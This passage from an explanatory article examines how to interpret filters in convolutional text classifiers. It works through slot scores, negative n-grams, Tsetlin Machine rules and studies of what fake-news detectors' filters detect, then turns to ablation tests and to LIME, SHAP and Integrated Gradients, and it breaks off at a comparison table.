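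To look for families, they first discard the n-grams that score below the filter's threshold. They then treat the slot scores of each remaining n-gram as the coordinates of a point, so a trigram has three, and group the points with the mean shift algorithm, which moves each point step by step towards the densest region nearby. Points that end up in the same place form a cluster. The user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, but the setting for how far "nearby" reaches affects how many there are.

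For one filter in a network trained on Yelp reviews of businesses, the algorithm found two clusters, with 83% and 17% of the n-grams:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cluster 1 (83%), average** | 0.75 | 1.97 | 2.79 |
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 |
| also well worth | 1.83 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| a well oiled | 0.75 | 3.06 | 4.84 |
| **Cluster 2 (17%), average** | 2.87 | 2.17 | 0.12 |
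| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 |

Most phrases in the first family combine a filler word, an intensifier and a word of praise. In the second, "go wrong" produces nearly all of the filter's response, and the third word hardly matters. Responding to "go wrong" makes sense for a filter that favours "positive", because Yelp reviewers nearly always use these words in phrases such as "can't go wrong".

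The averages for the two clusters add up to 5.51 and 5.16, so after pooling, the output layer receives a similar number from either cluster and cannot distinguish them. Someone who named the filter "enthusiastic praise" after its largest cluster would misread every verdict in which "go wrong" set the pooled value.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a much larger model. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, they recorded how strongly news articles on different topics activated single neurons in a Llama language model. One neuron was mainly associated with science and technology. Articles near its average activation for that topic were about computer chips, but those at the upper end of the range also covered business matters such as subscription plans. The highest-scoring articles were therefore less typical of the topic than those near the average. They separate a neuron's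 topics by the size of the activation, which would not work for the Yelp filter because its two families have similar totals and differ only in which slots produce them.

Clustering slot scores groups phrases by which slots are active and ignores what the words mean. If a filter gave "a shocking truth" and "the leaked emails" the same pattern of low, medium and high scores, the algorithm would put them in one cluster, so a reader still has to look at the phrases. Jacovi and colleagues say that filters often detect several families of phrases, but they don't report how many of their filters do.

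### Words that rule a phrase out

Slot scores can be negative, and then a single word can sink an otherwise high-scoring phrase. This table shows four trigrams for one filter in the electronics network:

| Trigram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is extremely useful | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.50 |
| is only useful | 2.30 | −2.82 | 3.96 | 3.44 |
| is not useful | 2.30 | −3.40 | 3.96 | 2.86 |
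| is extremely limited | 2.30 | 3.24 | −2.80 | 2.74 |

Replacing "extremely" with "not" lowers the phrase's score by 6.64. Of this, 3.24 comes from removing "extremely" and 3.40 from adding "not". A neutral word with a slot score of zero would have left the phrase's score at 6.26. "Not" also scores −2.60 in slot 1 of the same filter and −2.49 in slot 3, so it lowers the score wherever it appears.

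Words that lower a filter's score are missing from a list of its top-scoring phrases. To find them, Jacovi and colleagues take each top-scoring n-gram in a cluster and look for n-grams that differ from it by one word and fall below the filter's threshold. They keep the lowest-scoring ones, which they call negative n-grams.

A phrase can fall below the threshold just because it lost its highest-scoring word. To find out whether a penalty was decisive, Jacovi and colleagues remove the negative slot scores and check whether the rest of the phrase would pass. Suppose the threshold is 6 (an invented figure). Without its negative score, "is not useful" scores 6.26 and passes, so the penalty for "not" was decisive. "Is extremely limited" reaches only 5.54 without its negative score, so losing "useful" was enough to keep it below the threshold.

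A penalty of this kind removes evidence for one class but adds none for the other. If the filter favours "positive", "is not useful" can count as criticism only through a different filter. In a long text the penalty may make no difference, because "is extremely useful" may appear elsewhere and pooling keeps only the filter's highest score.

### A full description of a filter

Jacovi and colleagues combine these pieces into a standard description. It gives the class that the filter favours, its threshold, and the threshold's purity and coverage (the share of values that pass it). It then lists the filter's families of phrases. Each family comes with its top n-grams, and each of these with its activation, slot scores and negative n-grams. For a news classifier, such a description might look like this (all entries are invented):

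| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Class favoured | fake |
| Threshold | 3.0, with purity 0.80 and coverage 30% |
| Family 1, 70% of n-grams | "the shocking truth": 0.3 + 2.1 + 2.6 = 5.0 |
| Its negative n-gram | "no shocking truth": −2.4 + 2.1 + 2.6 = 2.3 |
| Family 2, 30% of n-grams | "wake up America": 2.4 + 1.9 + 0.1 = 4.4 |
| Its negative n-gram | "wake up early": 2.4 + 1.9 − 1.8 = 2.5 |

This is much more informative than a list of phrases or a word count, but it leaves out the size of the filter's margin weight. Two filters can have identical descriptions even if one moves verdicts ten times as much as the other. Adding the weight would take one more line, and sorting the filters by their typical contribution would help a reader decide where to start.

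The amount of reading is a bigger obstacle. For a network with 300 filters, two families per filter, five phrases per family and three negative n-grams per phrase, someone would have to read 3,000 phrases and 9,000 negative n-grams. Jacovi and colleagues used small networks with only 10 or 50 filters for each n-gram length.

### One importance score for each word

Marzban and Crick (2021), in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, avoid this volume by ranking single words across all filters at once. Their network, trained on 50,000 film reviews, has two convolutional layers and pools over pairs of neighbouring activations instead of the whole text, so phrases can't be traced as they can in Kim's design. They studied the first layer, which has 32 filters with five slots each.

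In one experiment, researchers shuffled the slots within each filter, froze the shuffled layer, and retrained the rest of the network. A filter that had produced a high activation for "still working perfect" might now produce one for "perfect still working" instead. Accuracy fell only from 83.2% to 81.4%. When they shuffled slots across all the filters, it fell to 78.5%, compared with 67.9% for a first layer of random weights. They concluded that the values in the filters matter much more than their order.

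This is fair evidence that a network can classify reviews well without much word order in its first layer. It doesn't show that the original filters ignored order, because the later layers could adapt to the shuffling. Marzban and Crick also removed stop words before training. These may have included "not", one of the words whose position matters most.

Their importance score multiplies each number in a word's embedding by the matching weight, in every slot of every filter, and adds up the absolute values:

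$$\text{importance}(w) = \sum_{f}\sum_{s}\sum_{i} \left| w_i \, F_{fsi} \right|$$

Here $f$ runs over the filters, $s$ over the slots and $i$ over the numbers in the embedding. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the importance score can't show whether a word counts for or against a class. The score can also be high for a word that no filter responds to. For example, if a word's embedding is (3, 3) and a slot's weights are (1, −1), the slot score is 3 − 3 = 0, but the word's importance is 3 + 3 = 6.

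Even so, the ranking picks out useful words. A new network trained on only the top 5% of the vocabulary, 1,169 words, reached 84.4% accuracy, against 85.3% with all the words and 64.3% with a random 5%. The random selection is a weak baseline, however, because most words in any vocabulary are rare, so many reviews will be left nearly empty. The most frequent 5% would have been a fairer comparison. The test also shows which words are sufficient for the task, not what the original filters detect.

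### Filters built to be readable

Another approach is to force a network to learn filters that need no interpretation. Pinto and Paquette (2025) did this in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*. Their network detects when students using an algebra program are "gaming the system", which means getting through exercises by guessing or exploiting the hints. It receives sequences of five actions, each described by yes-or-no features such as "asked for help" or "gave a similar answer".

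Each filter covers three consecutive student actions. During training, penalties push every weight towards 0 or 1, limit the number of 1s, and discourage combinations that could never occur. The trained filter works as a checklist, matching a sequence only if it has every feature marked 1. A single match is enough to flag the student. The output layer has no learned weights, so the filters contain everything the model has learned.

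The final network had 132 of them. Its agreement with an expert's labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.319. On the same test data, thirteen rules written with an expert's help had scored 0.330, and a less readable combination of statistical models had scored 0.376. So the constraints reduced accuracy somewhat. The network's patterns were also more complex than the expert's, with an average of 12 features per checklist compared with 4.9 for the expert's patterns of the same length. The network learned none of the expert's patterns. Training stalled so often that Pinto and Paquette restarted it dozens of times. They have not yet tested whether people understand the explanations.

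The method requires features that already mean something to people. In news, words could be those features, and *Interpretable Recognition of Cognitive Distortions in Natural Language Texts* (2025) builds filters that each match one phrase from a dictionary. Anyone can read such a filter, but it loses the main benefit of embeddings. A filter for "shocking truth about" would score "startling truth about" no higher than the same phrase with an unrelated word in place of "startling".

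### Classifying fake news with explicit word rules

The Tsetlin Machine replaces filters with logical rules. *Explainable Tsetlin Machine framework for fake news detection with credibility score assessment* (Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao, 2021) uses one to classify articles from the PolitiFact and GossipCop collections. The machine records only whether each word is present in an article. A rule might be "insider AND rumors AND NOT season" (an invented example). Each rule that an article satisfies adds a vote for or against a class, and the votes determine the classification. During training, rewards and penalties raise or lower a counter for each word in each rule, and the counter's value determines whether the rule includes that word.

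With 10,000 rules, accuracy was 87.1% on PolitiFact and 84.2% on GossipCop, slightly below BERT's 88% and 85%. The same comparison lists a convolutional network at 65.3% and 73.9%, but these figures came from earlier papers and look too low. About 76% of the GossipCop articles are real, so always answering "real" would have been more accurate than that network. The GossipCop figure that Patel and Jha reproduce is also nearly seven points higher than the 73.9% listed.

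The rules don't capture word order, so they can't distinguish "police accuse senator" from "senator accuse police", though even a trigram filter can. "NOT" in a rule means that a word is absent from the article, not that a sentence contains negation.

The rules are also less readable than they sound, because most of their conditions concern absent words. In the rules for fake PolitiFact articles, the most frequent present word, "trump", occurred 297 times, while the absence of "candidate" occurred 529 times. In the rules for true articles, the absence of "trump" occurred 1,252 times. When an article satisfies a rule by not containing "candidate" or "debate", the reader has nothing to look at in the text. Bhattarai and colleagues warn that the lists do not mean all news about Trump is fake, since each vote depends on the whole combination of words.

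The "credibility score" is also easy to misread because it rises with the votes for "fake", so the least trustworthy articles score highest. It converts the difference between the votes for "fake" and for "true" into a number from 0 to 1, much as a convolutional network converts its margin into a probability.

Long rules are a further problem. Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues (2023), in *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size*, found averages of 22 to 143 conditions per rule on five text collections. They made the machine expel conditions from any rule that exceeded a set limit. On BBC sports articles, a limit of eight cut the average from 44 conditions to about two and raised accuracy from 94.1% to 99.1%. On other collections, suitable limits reduced accuracy little or not at all. Rules this short are easy to read one at a time, but they are close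 to a plain list of words, and the machine for the BBC articles still had 8,000 of them.

Sliding the rules along the text like filters could recover some word order. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025) applies this approach to images and notes that sliding rules are harder to interpret.

Word rules also miss similarities in meaning, which lowers their accuracy. Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Clusters are All You Need*, report that a plain Tsetlin Machine sorts news articles by topic with 88.3% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for a large version of BERT. They raised the Tsetlin Machine's accuracy to 94.8% by using BERT to group similar articles, learning keywords for each group, and adding them to every article in the group before applying the rules. The rules remain readable, but a rule can now fire because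 of a word that the article doesn't contain, and explaining why that word was added requires explaining how BERT grouped the articles.

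## What filters in fake-news classifiers were found to detect

Few studies have examined the filters of a network trained on fake news. The most detailed is a 2018 MIT project, described in O'Brien's thesis and a later workshop paper by O'Brien, Latessa, Evangelopoulos and Boix. Two later projects applied related methods to political and celebrity news, and to Twitter users who share false stories.

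### The MIT network and its data

Both MIT documents use a one-layer network with 128 trigram filters. The fake articles come from the Kaggle collection, which covers 244 websites blacklisted by the BS Detector browser extension. The real ones come from the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*. All the articles appeared between 26 October and 25 November 2016, around the US presidential election.

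The thesis and the paper report different experiments, so their figures should be kept apart:

| | Thesis | Workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | about 12,000 fake and 11,000 real | 7,401 fake and 8,999 real, after stricter cleaning |
| Accuracy on a random test set | 95.8% of 5,504 articles | 93.5% of 4,000 articles |
| Phrases traced | 10 trigrams at each end of the ranking | the top 20 filters for each article |
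| Source of the word lists | articles on all topics | articles mentioning Trump, none of them used in training |
| Words printed | the full lists | a random sample |

O'Brien also looked up the 244 websites in OpenSources, a catalogue that sorts unreliable sites by type. Sites listed under "bias" or "conspiracy" supplied 39% of the fake articles, satirical sites 9%, and sites listed as "fake" only 4%. The network therefore learned to separate two newspapers from a broad mixture of websites, and much of what those websites published was probably not made up.

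### Naming the filters

Only the thesis describes individual filters. For each one, O'Brien used the cruder summary described earlier, listing the ten most frequent words in its winning trigrams, and then chose a name for what they seemed to have in common. The table gives five of the ten words for six filters:

| O'Brien's name | Some of the most frequent words |
|---|---|
| Corruption | corrupt, evil, mainstream, media, terrorists |
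| Spokespeople | election, phone, said, spokesman, spokeswoman |
| Sports | biggest, coach, home, league, live |
| References; citations | article, related, source, translated, twitter |
| Possibilities | could, likely, unlikely, willing, would |
| Numbers | five, four, next, running, three |

The last two filters belong to a second network, which O'Brien trained only on articles without the word "election".

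Some of these names fit well, such as "possibilities", where most of the listed words express likelihood or willingness. Others have much less support. Only two of the ten words listed for the "seasonal" filter, "thanksgiving" and "autumn", relate to seasons. The other eight are "new", "short", "home", "live", "posted", "ms", "sharp" and "us". "Live" and "read" each appear on four of the ten lists from the main network, so they are weak evidence of what any one filter detects. They may come from web-page text around the articles.

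The thesis prints 20 such descriptions as examples, ten from each of two networks, and O'Brien reports that the results for other networks were similarly cohesive. This apparent cohesion is weak evidence that the filters specialise, because annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study found patterns just as readily for random combinations of neurons. A similar test would mix the winning trigrams of several filters at random and see whether a person could still name a pattern in them.

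O'Brien also noticed that some filters seemed to respond to two patterns at once. The list for the filter named "entertainment; negotiations" includes "games", "drama" and "league" as well as "deal" and "trade". These could be two families of phrases like those Jacovi and colleagues separated by clustering slot scores.

The descriptions leave out which class each filter favours. The "possibilities" filter might favour "real" because careful journalists hedge, but its output weights could just as well favour "fake".

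### Exaggeration and caution

O'Brien sorts the words from the traced phrases by part of speech and sees a difference in style between the "fake" and "real" lists. The "fake" list includes sweeping words such as "everyone" and "everything", insults such as "idiot" and "traitors", and conclusive verbs such as "confirmed", "prove" and "revealed". The "real" list includes "economist", "scientists" and "survey", and more tentative verbs such as "suggested" and "expected". O'Brien concludes that fake news exaggerates, generalises and makes unsupported claims, while real news hedges and refers to sources and evidence. MIT News' *Peering under the hood of fake-news detectors* similarly contrasts the "exaggerations and superlatives" of fake news with the "conservative word choices" of real news.

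The adverbs are the best place to test this reading, because hedging and exaggeration often depend on them. The thesis lists 15 adverbs for "real" and 24 for "fake". Many are neither cautious nor emphatic, such as "later" and "soon". The others can be sorted roughly as follows:

| | "Real" list | "Fake" list |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | largely, often, partly, possibly, slightly, sometimes | apparently, approximately, nearly, perhaps, probably, reportedly |
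| Emphatic | extremely, particularly, urgently | completely, entirely, grossly, never, obviously, precisely, totally, truly |

O'Brien's discussion quotes all six cautious adverbs from the "real" list and all eight emphatic ones from the "fake" list, but none of the other nine cautious or emphatic adverbs in the two lists. With those included, cautious words make up 40% of the "real" adverbs and 25% of the "fake" ones, while emphatic words make up 20% and 33%. The difference is in the direction O'Brien describes but modest, and moving two or three words would change it considerably.

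The adjectives are less clear. The thesis's "real" list includes "fantastic", "spectacular" and "extreme", and its "fake" list includes "administrative", "economic" and "previous". In the sample in O'Brien and colleagues' paper, the "fake" adjectives include "moderate", "standard" and "bipartisan", and the "real" ones include "fierce", "worst", "chaotic" and "lame". A reader who saw those words without their headings might well swap the two lists. Each list in the paper has exactly one superlative, "largest" for "fake" and "worst" for "real". The verb "seems", a typical hedge, is on the "real" list in the thesis and the "fake" list in the paper.

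O'Brien also sees a possible tendency to overstate in fake news, because the number words for "fake" are "hundred", "thousand" and "millions", while those for "real" are "five" and "six". But the cleaning had removed all digits, so the lists contain only numbers that writers spelled out. The difference could come from publications' style rules on whether to write "3,000" or "three thousand".

The claim that real news cites its sources is plausible, but single words can't establish it. "Scientists" could come from "scientists at Oxford" or "scientists are lying" (both invented examples). The full trigrams would settle many such cases, but the thesis and the paper include only a few.

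The network's errors give O'Brien's reading some support. Opinion pieces made up 9% of the *New York Times* articles but 32% of those that the network wrongly classified as fake. Opinion writers tend to make stronger claims than reporters, so a filter for emphatic language would produce this pattern. But the network misclassified none of the *Guardian*'s football articles, although football made up 7% of the newspaper's articles and football reporting is often emphatic too. The network probably recognized those articles as real by their subject.

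Two comparisons from outside the MIT data also make it more likely that false and trustworthy articles differ in style. Science News' *People are bad at spotting fake news. Can computer programs do better?* describes a comparison by Benjamin Horne and Sibel Adali of 75 articles from trusted outlets and 75 from blacklisted sites. The false articles had more adverbs, fewer quotes and fewer technical words. Science News Explores' *Scientists enlist computers to hunt down fake news* covers another comparison, in which false stories contained more words of certainty, such as "always", "never" and "proven". These findings can't show that the MIT network's filters relied on such differences.

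### How dropping shared words shapes the lists

To make the thesis's lists, O'Brien pooled the trigrams that most favoured "real" with those that most opposed "fake", and did the reverse for "fake". O'Brien then took the 1,000 most frequent words from each pool and removed any that appeared in both sets. Each word in the paper's lists is also exclusive to one class.

The thesis treats a place on a list as very telling, on the grounds that the word hardly appeared in the other class's most important trigrams. That doesn't follow. Suppose a word needs 40 occurrences to reach the top thousand in either pool. If "sombre" occurs 41 times in the "real" pool and 39 times in the "fake" pool, it goes on the "real" list, although the difference means nothing. If "according" occurs 9,000 times in the "real" pool and 300 times in the "fake" pool, it disappears from both lists, although it is thirty times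 as frequent in one as in the other. (All these counts are invented.)

"Said" may be a real example of such a loss. It is among the most frequent words for three of the ten filters O'Brien describes in the main network, yet it is on neither list. The simplest explanation is that it was in both top thousands. If so, the procedure removed one of the words that appeared most often in the network's winning phrases, and the lists don't show which class the word favoured.

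Removing shared words therefore makes the two vocabularies look more distinct than they are. It also favours words of medium frequency, since very frequent words tend to be shared and rare ones never reach the top thousand. This could explain why the lists contain so many words tied to particular subjects, such as "ballet", "opera" and "vineyard" in the "real" list and "aliens", "marijuana" and "tomb" in the "fake" list.

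Counting words also ignores how much each phrase contributed. O'Brien describes a fake article about aliens that the network classified correctly. The phrases traced to "real", which included "narrow spectral range" and "the shape of", contributed much less than the phrases about aliens. The count also treats the three words of a trigram alike, so "extremely" could be on the "real" list only because it often appeared next to a word that a filter responded to. Slot scores would show whether this happened, but neither document reports them.

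A fairer list would rank words by their total share of the contributions to the margin. It would keep "said" and show whether the word pushed the classification toward fake or real. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that each word in their lists was useful to the detector in at least one article.

### Topics and style in PolitiFact and GossipCop

Del Tredici and Fernández (2020) used a method closer to this in *Words are the Window to the Soul*, weighting phrases by their effect on the output. They trained one-layer networks on the PolitiFact and GossipCop parts of FakeNewsNet, with filters for single words, bigrams and trigrams. They put a marker before every word in capitals and then converted the text to lower case, so the network could still detect capitals as a feature of style.

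For an n-gram with activation $a$ in filter $j$, they calculate one importance value for each class:

$$F = a\,W_{\text{fake},j}, \qquad R = a\,W_{\text{real},j}$$

Del Tredici and Fernández add up an n-gram's values if several filters select it. An n-gram with an activation of 2.0 and output weights of +0.6 for "fake" and −0.4 for "real" has $F = 1.2$ and $R = -0.8$. The difference, 2.0, is the n-gram's contribution to the margin. They keep only n-grams whose difference between the two values is more than one standard deviation above the average. They also report that a large positive value for one class usually comes with a large negative value for the other, which fits how two-class softmax training changes a filter's output weights.

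They then use ready-made dictionaries to group the n-grams into categories. Empath, a dictionary of topics, puts "missile" and "army" under War, for example, and another dictionary, LIWC, identifies function words such as pronouns. Punctuation, capitals and proper names have their own categories. A category's importance is the sum of its n-grams' values.

With only the news text as input, the networks reached F-scores of 0.865 on PolitiFact and 0.641 on GossipCop. The F-score combines the share of fake articles that the network labels fake with the share of its "fake" labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Random guessing in proportion to the class sizes scored 0.48 and 0.33. The GossipCop network did better than chance but still made many mistakes, so its filters are a less reliable guide to how fake and real celebrity news differ.

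In PolitiFact, the topics Negative Emotions and Death counted towards "fake", while Government and Politics counted towards "real". In both datasets, proper names and topics related to violence, such as Crime and Aggression, were important for identifying fake news. The important categories for identifying real news were all topics from its own field in both datasets, and none were categories of style.

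Del Tredici and Fernández infer that fake stories often link a famous person to some negative event. That person is usually Trump in PolitiFact and a celebrity in GossipCop. This is a reasonable guess, but the category totals don't show that the name and the event appear in the same article. Dictionaries also assign words to topics regardless of context, so "shot" could count towards violence in a story about a film director.

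Grouping has an advantage over the MIT word lists because a category sums many phrases and so does not depend on whether one word narrowly reaches a cut-off. But grouping can find only what the dictionaries contain. Del Tredici and Fernández report no category for hedging, so their results neither support nor contradict O'Brien on that point.

### The language of people who spread fake news

Del Tredici and Fernández mainly aimed to classify a story by the language of the people who shared it. They collected earlier tweets and profile descriptions from about 20,700 users for PolitiFact and 62,500 for GossipCop, and kept only users who had shared a single story from the dataset. The tweets alone gave an F-score of 0.812 on PolitiFact. Adding them to the news text raised the score from 0.865 to 0.888 on PolitiFact and from 0.641 to 0.710 on GossipCop.

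In both datasets, users who shared fake stories wrote about emotions, family, friendship, animals and religion, and used more first-person pronouns, emojis, capitals, and question and exclamation marks. These features had little to do with politics or celebrities, which is good evidence that the networks were detecting more than the subject of the story. The language of users who shared real stories depended mostly on the dataset.

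*Fake News Spreaders Detection* (Siino, Di Nuovo and colleagues, 2022) found almost the opposite for several of these features in a different set of Twitter users. The study used 100 tweets from each of 500 Spanish-language and 500 English-language accounts, half of which had spread fake news. Its convolutional network correctly classified 81.5% of the Spanish test accounts and 71.5% of the English ones, better than any of the six transformers it was compared with.

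The network that Siino and colleagues studied has 32 filters, each covering 32 tokens, enough for up to three whole tweets. They chose 15 users at random from each class and read the windows where the filters had their highest and lowest activations. They concluded that fewer filters might have been enough, because most of them peaked in nearly the same window. For fake-news spreaders, the windows with the highest activations contained home remedies, shocking videos and music news. For the other users, they contained complete questions, strings of mentions of other accounts, politics and emojis. A separate grammatical analysis of the tweets showed that non-spreaders used the first person more, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

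This reading is less certain than a trace in a one-layer network. Several layers lie between the filters and the classification, so a high activation in one filter can push the result either way. A window of 32 tokens also contains many phrases, and the reader has to guess which of them mattered. Siino and colleagues warn that the network may only have learned topics, associating music with spreaders and politics with everyone else.

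Even so, the grammatical analysis doesn't depend on the filters, so the disagreement about the first person is probably real. The two studies differ in language, in how they chose users and in what the users shared. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so it would be premature to claim that fake-news spreaders in general write in the first person.

### Patterns that recur

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined the ISOT corpus, which combines 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma used a linear model, which has no filters and gives each word or word pair one weight. The words weighted most strongly toward "real" included "said" and the names of weekdays, and those weighted most strongly toward "fake" included "video", "featured" and "image".

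| Pattern | Counts towards "fake" | Counts towards "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and enemies | MIT lists ("enemy", "terror"); PolitiFact and GossipCop news | MIT lists ("died", "jailed") |
| Videos and images | MIT lists ("image"); ISOT; Spanish-language spreaders | |
| Religion | MIT lists ("gods", "divine"); spreaders in Del Tredici and Fernández | |
| Reported speech | | MIT lists ("spokesman"); ISOT ("said") |
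| Politics | | PolitiFact news; Spanish-language non-spreaders |
| First person, questions and emojis | Spreaders in Del Tredici and Fernández | Non-spreaders in Siino and colleagues |

References to videos and images recur most consistently, and they are among the patterns least connected to truth. A website that embeds videos and credits its pictures in the text will produce these words whether or not its stories are accurate. Reported speech is more plausibly a sign of careful journalism, but it may also reflect news agencies' fixed ways of writing it. The agreement between the MIT and ISOT data is weaker evidence than it seems, because both take their fake articles from unreliable websites of about the same period, and some of the websites may be the same.

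Whether political phrases point to fake news depends on the corpus. Siino and colleagues compared word frequencies and found that political words were more typical of non-spreaders in Spanish but of spreaders in English, where non-spreaders wrote more about television and fashion. A filter for political phrases would therefore have opposite weights in the two networks. Other researchers' word counts support the contrast between hedging and exaggeration, but among these filter readings only the MIT study reports it. Preslav Nakov, a computer scientist quoted by MIT News, asked how anyone could be sure that such a network had not just learned the style of the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*.

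There appears to be no filter-by-filter study of a news classifier from 2025 or 2026. Sikosana (2026), in *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?*, trained a network much like Kim's on two collections of COVID-19 messages and describes its filters as "learnable phrase detectors", but does not examine which phrases they detect. Siwek and colleagues come closer by explaining individual classifications made by a convolutional network trained on ISOT. They use three general-purpose methods (SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients) that score each word's influence on the output. The highlighted words cluster in short stretches, as one would expect from five-word filters, but Siwek and colleagues do not describe what any individual filter detects.

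## Testing whether the listed phrases drive the verdict

Trace-back shows which phrase supplied a filter's pooled value and how much that value added to the margin, but not whether the verdict would have changed without that phrase. Readers may well assume it would have, but the only way to find out is to alter the text or the network and test the result.

### When the runner-up takes over

In the three-filter network traced earlier, "are hiding everything" won filter A and contributed +2.0 to a margin of 1.2. Suppose the phrase won no other filter, and someone removes it without disturbing anything else. Filter A then passes on its next-highest activation, so the effect depends on the runner-up:

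| Runner-up's activation in filter A | Filter A's new contribution | New margin | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | +1.84 | 1.04 | 74% |
| 1.1 | +0.88 | 0.08 | 52% |
| zero or less | 0 | −0.8 | 31% |

The phrase's contribution was 2.0 in all three cases, but the verdict flips only in the last. If $r_j$ is the value of filter $j$'s runner-up after ReLU, removing the n-gram at position $i$ lowers the margin by

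$$\sum_{j:\, i^*_j = i} v_j\,(p_j - r_j)$$

This equals the n-gram's contribution only if every runner-up is zero. That will be rare in a 1,000-word article, where each trigram filter has 997 other candidates.

If "said on Tuesday" appears nine times, removing one occurrence changes nothing, however much the phrase contributes. Similar wording has almost the same effect, because a filter that gives "shocking truth about" a high score will probably give "startling truth about" one too. A good test also removes phrases in groups, because removing them one at a time can make it look as if none of them matters, even if removing them all would flip the verdict.

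### Deleting words and masking them

In practice, deleting a phrase also changes the trigrams around it. Without "are hiding everything", the example text reads "They a spokesman said Monday". The deletion removes four of the six original trigrams, including "they are hiding", which supplied filter B's contribution of +0.5. It also adds a new one, "they a spokesman". If this new trigram scores below zero in every filter, the margin falls to −1.3, a drop of 2.5, which is more than the deleted phrase contributed. If it scores 2.0 in filter A, the margin is 0.3 and the verdict is still "fake". In the middle of a longer text, deleting three words removes five trigrams and adds two.

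Masking replaces each word with a placeholder, such as the padding token, instead of deleting it. The text keeps its length, and "they" doesn't end up next to "a spokesman". But the placeholders still form n-grams with the words around them, and the filters score these too. Even a placeholder whose embedding is all zeros can change the result. In the electronics filter described earlier, using one to mask "not" in "is not useful" would remove the penalty for "not" and more than double the phrase's score.

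The choice of placeholder can therefore change the result, as Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *MASE*. They add that the network may not treat the masked text as similar to the original. They instead leave the words in place and randomly stretch or shrink their embeddings a little. But such small changes would often miss the runner-up effect. For example, if the winning phrase's activation falls from 2.5 to 2.4, a runner-up at 2.3 still has no influence. They also still use masking to compare their method with others. In a recurrent network that sorts Reuters newswires by topic, masking the ten words that their method ranked highest made 73.2% of previously correct classifications wrong.

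*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a softer kind of masking, which sets a random share of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero. To test removal, the program zeroes a larger share for words with higher importance scores in the explanation. The altered input stays closer to real text, but the words are only partly removed.

In a one-layer network, the program can run a cleaner test by excluding one n-gram from max-pooling and taking each filter's maximum again from the saved activations. This changes no words and creates no n-grams, so it measures the runner-up effect exactly. The tester still has to decide how to handle overlapping n-grams. If the program blocks only "are hiding everything", filter A's new maximum comes from "they are hiding", which shares two of the three words. Blocking every trigram that contains any of the three words gives a margin of −1.3.

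### Necessary and sufficient phrases

Removing the listed phrases tests whether the verdict depends on them. The reverse test masks everything else to check whether the listed phrases are enough to produce the verdict. Masking most of a news article leaves a text unlike anything in the training data, so the result can be misleading.

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze run both tests inside the network instead. To switch off an n-gram, they set the pooled values of all the filters that selected it to zero. An n-gram that favours the verdict is necessary if switching it off changes the verdict. A set of such n-grams is sufficient if the verdict stays the same when all the others that favour it are switched off. They leave the n-grams that count against the verdict active, because otherwise nearly any such set would be sufficient.

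In a network with a linear output, these definitions can be checked by adding up contributions. For an article classified as fake, a phrase is necessary if its total contribution exceeds the margin. A set is sufficient if the positive contributions outside it add up to less than the margin. In the worked example, "are hiding everything" is necessary because its contribution of 2.0 exceeds the margin of 1.2. It is also sufficient because the only other positive contribution is 0.5, which is less than 1.2. The test therefore adds no information to the trace, though it presents the result more clearly. It is more useful in networks with extra layers before the output.

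Setting a pooled value to zero also prevents any runner-up from replacing it. "Are hiding everything" would therefore count as necessary even if, with the phrase deleted from the text, a runner-up at 2.3 kept the verdict at "fake". The test measures necessity only among the n-grams that max-pooling selected, so it can miss a substitute elsewhere in the article.

A verdict can also have no necessary phrase. Suppose four phrases contribute +0.8 each, and the opposing phrases and the constant add up to −1.2. The margin is 2.0, so removing any one of the four doesn't change the verdict. Any two of them are sufficient, so there are six sufficient pairs. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze's procedure searches for one set with the highest total contribution, and a reader who sees only the pair it returns could wrongly conclude that the other two phrases didn't matter.

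Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze take their examples from short texts. One network sorts questions by the kind of answer they require. In "How tall is the building?", the phrase "how tall" was sufficient for the class "number", but no phrase was necessary. Another network, for reviews, wrongly classified "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, with "not" both necessary and sufficient. When they deleted "not", the verdict changed to positive, which was consistent with the test inside the network. The researchers suspect that the training set of 2,250 sentences was too small for the network to learn when "not" introduces praise.

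### LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Three general-purpose methods also estimate how much each word affects a verdict, even in networks whose sums are too complicated to read directly.

LIME makes many copies of a text, each with some words removed, and records the network's output for each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present, with copies closer to the original counting more in the fit. The formula's weight for each word serves as the explanation of the network's output.

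SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a payout among players. A word's value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over all the orders in which the words could be added. The values and a baseline, usually the average output, add up to the output for the text. A text with $n$ words has $2^n$ combinations of present and missing words, so programs estimate the values from a sample of them.

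Integrated Gradients starts from an empty text, such as one made entirely of padding, and moves its embeddings in small steps towards those of the real text. At each step it measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's embedding. It then multiplies the average response by the total change in the embedding to get the word's score.

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose filter A's winner scores 2.5, its runner-up scores 2.3, and everything else scores zero or less. Treating each phrase as one unit and considering only this filter gives these effects on the margin:

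| Method | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-back | 2.00 | 0 |
| Removing one phrase at a time | 0.16 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1.08 | 0.92 |

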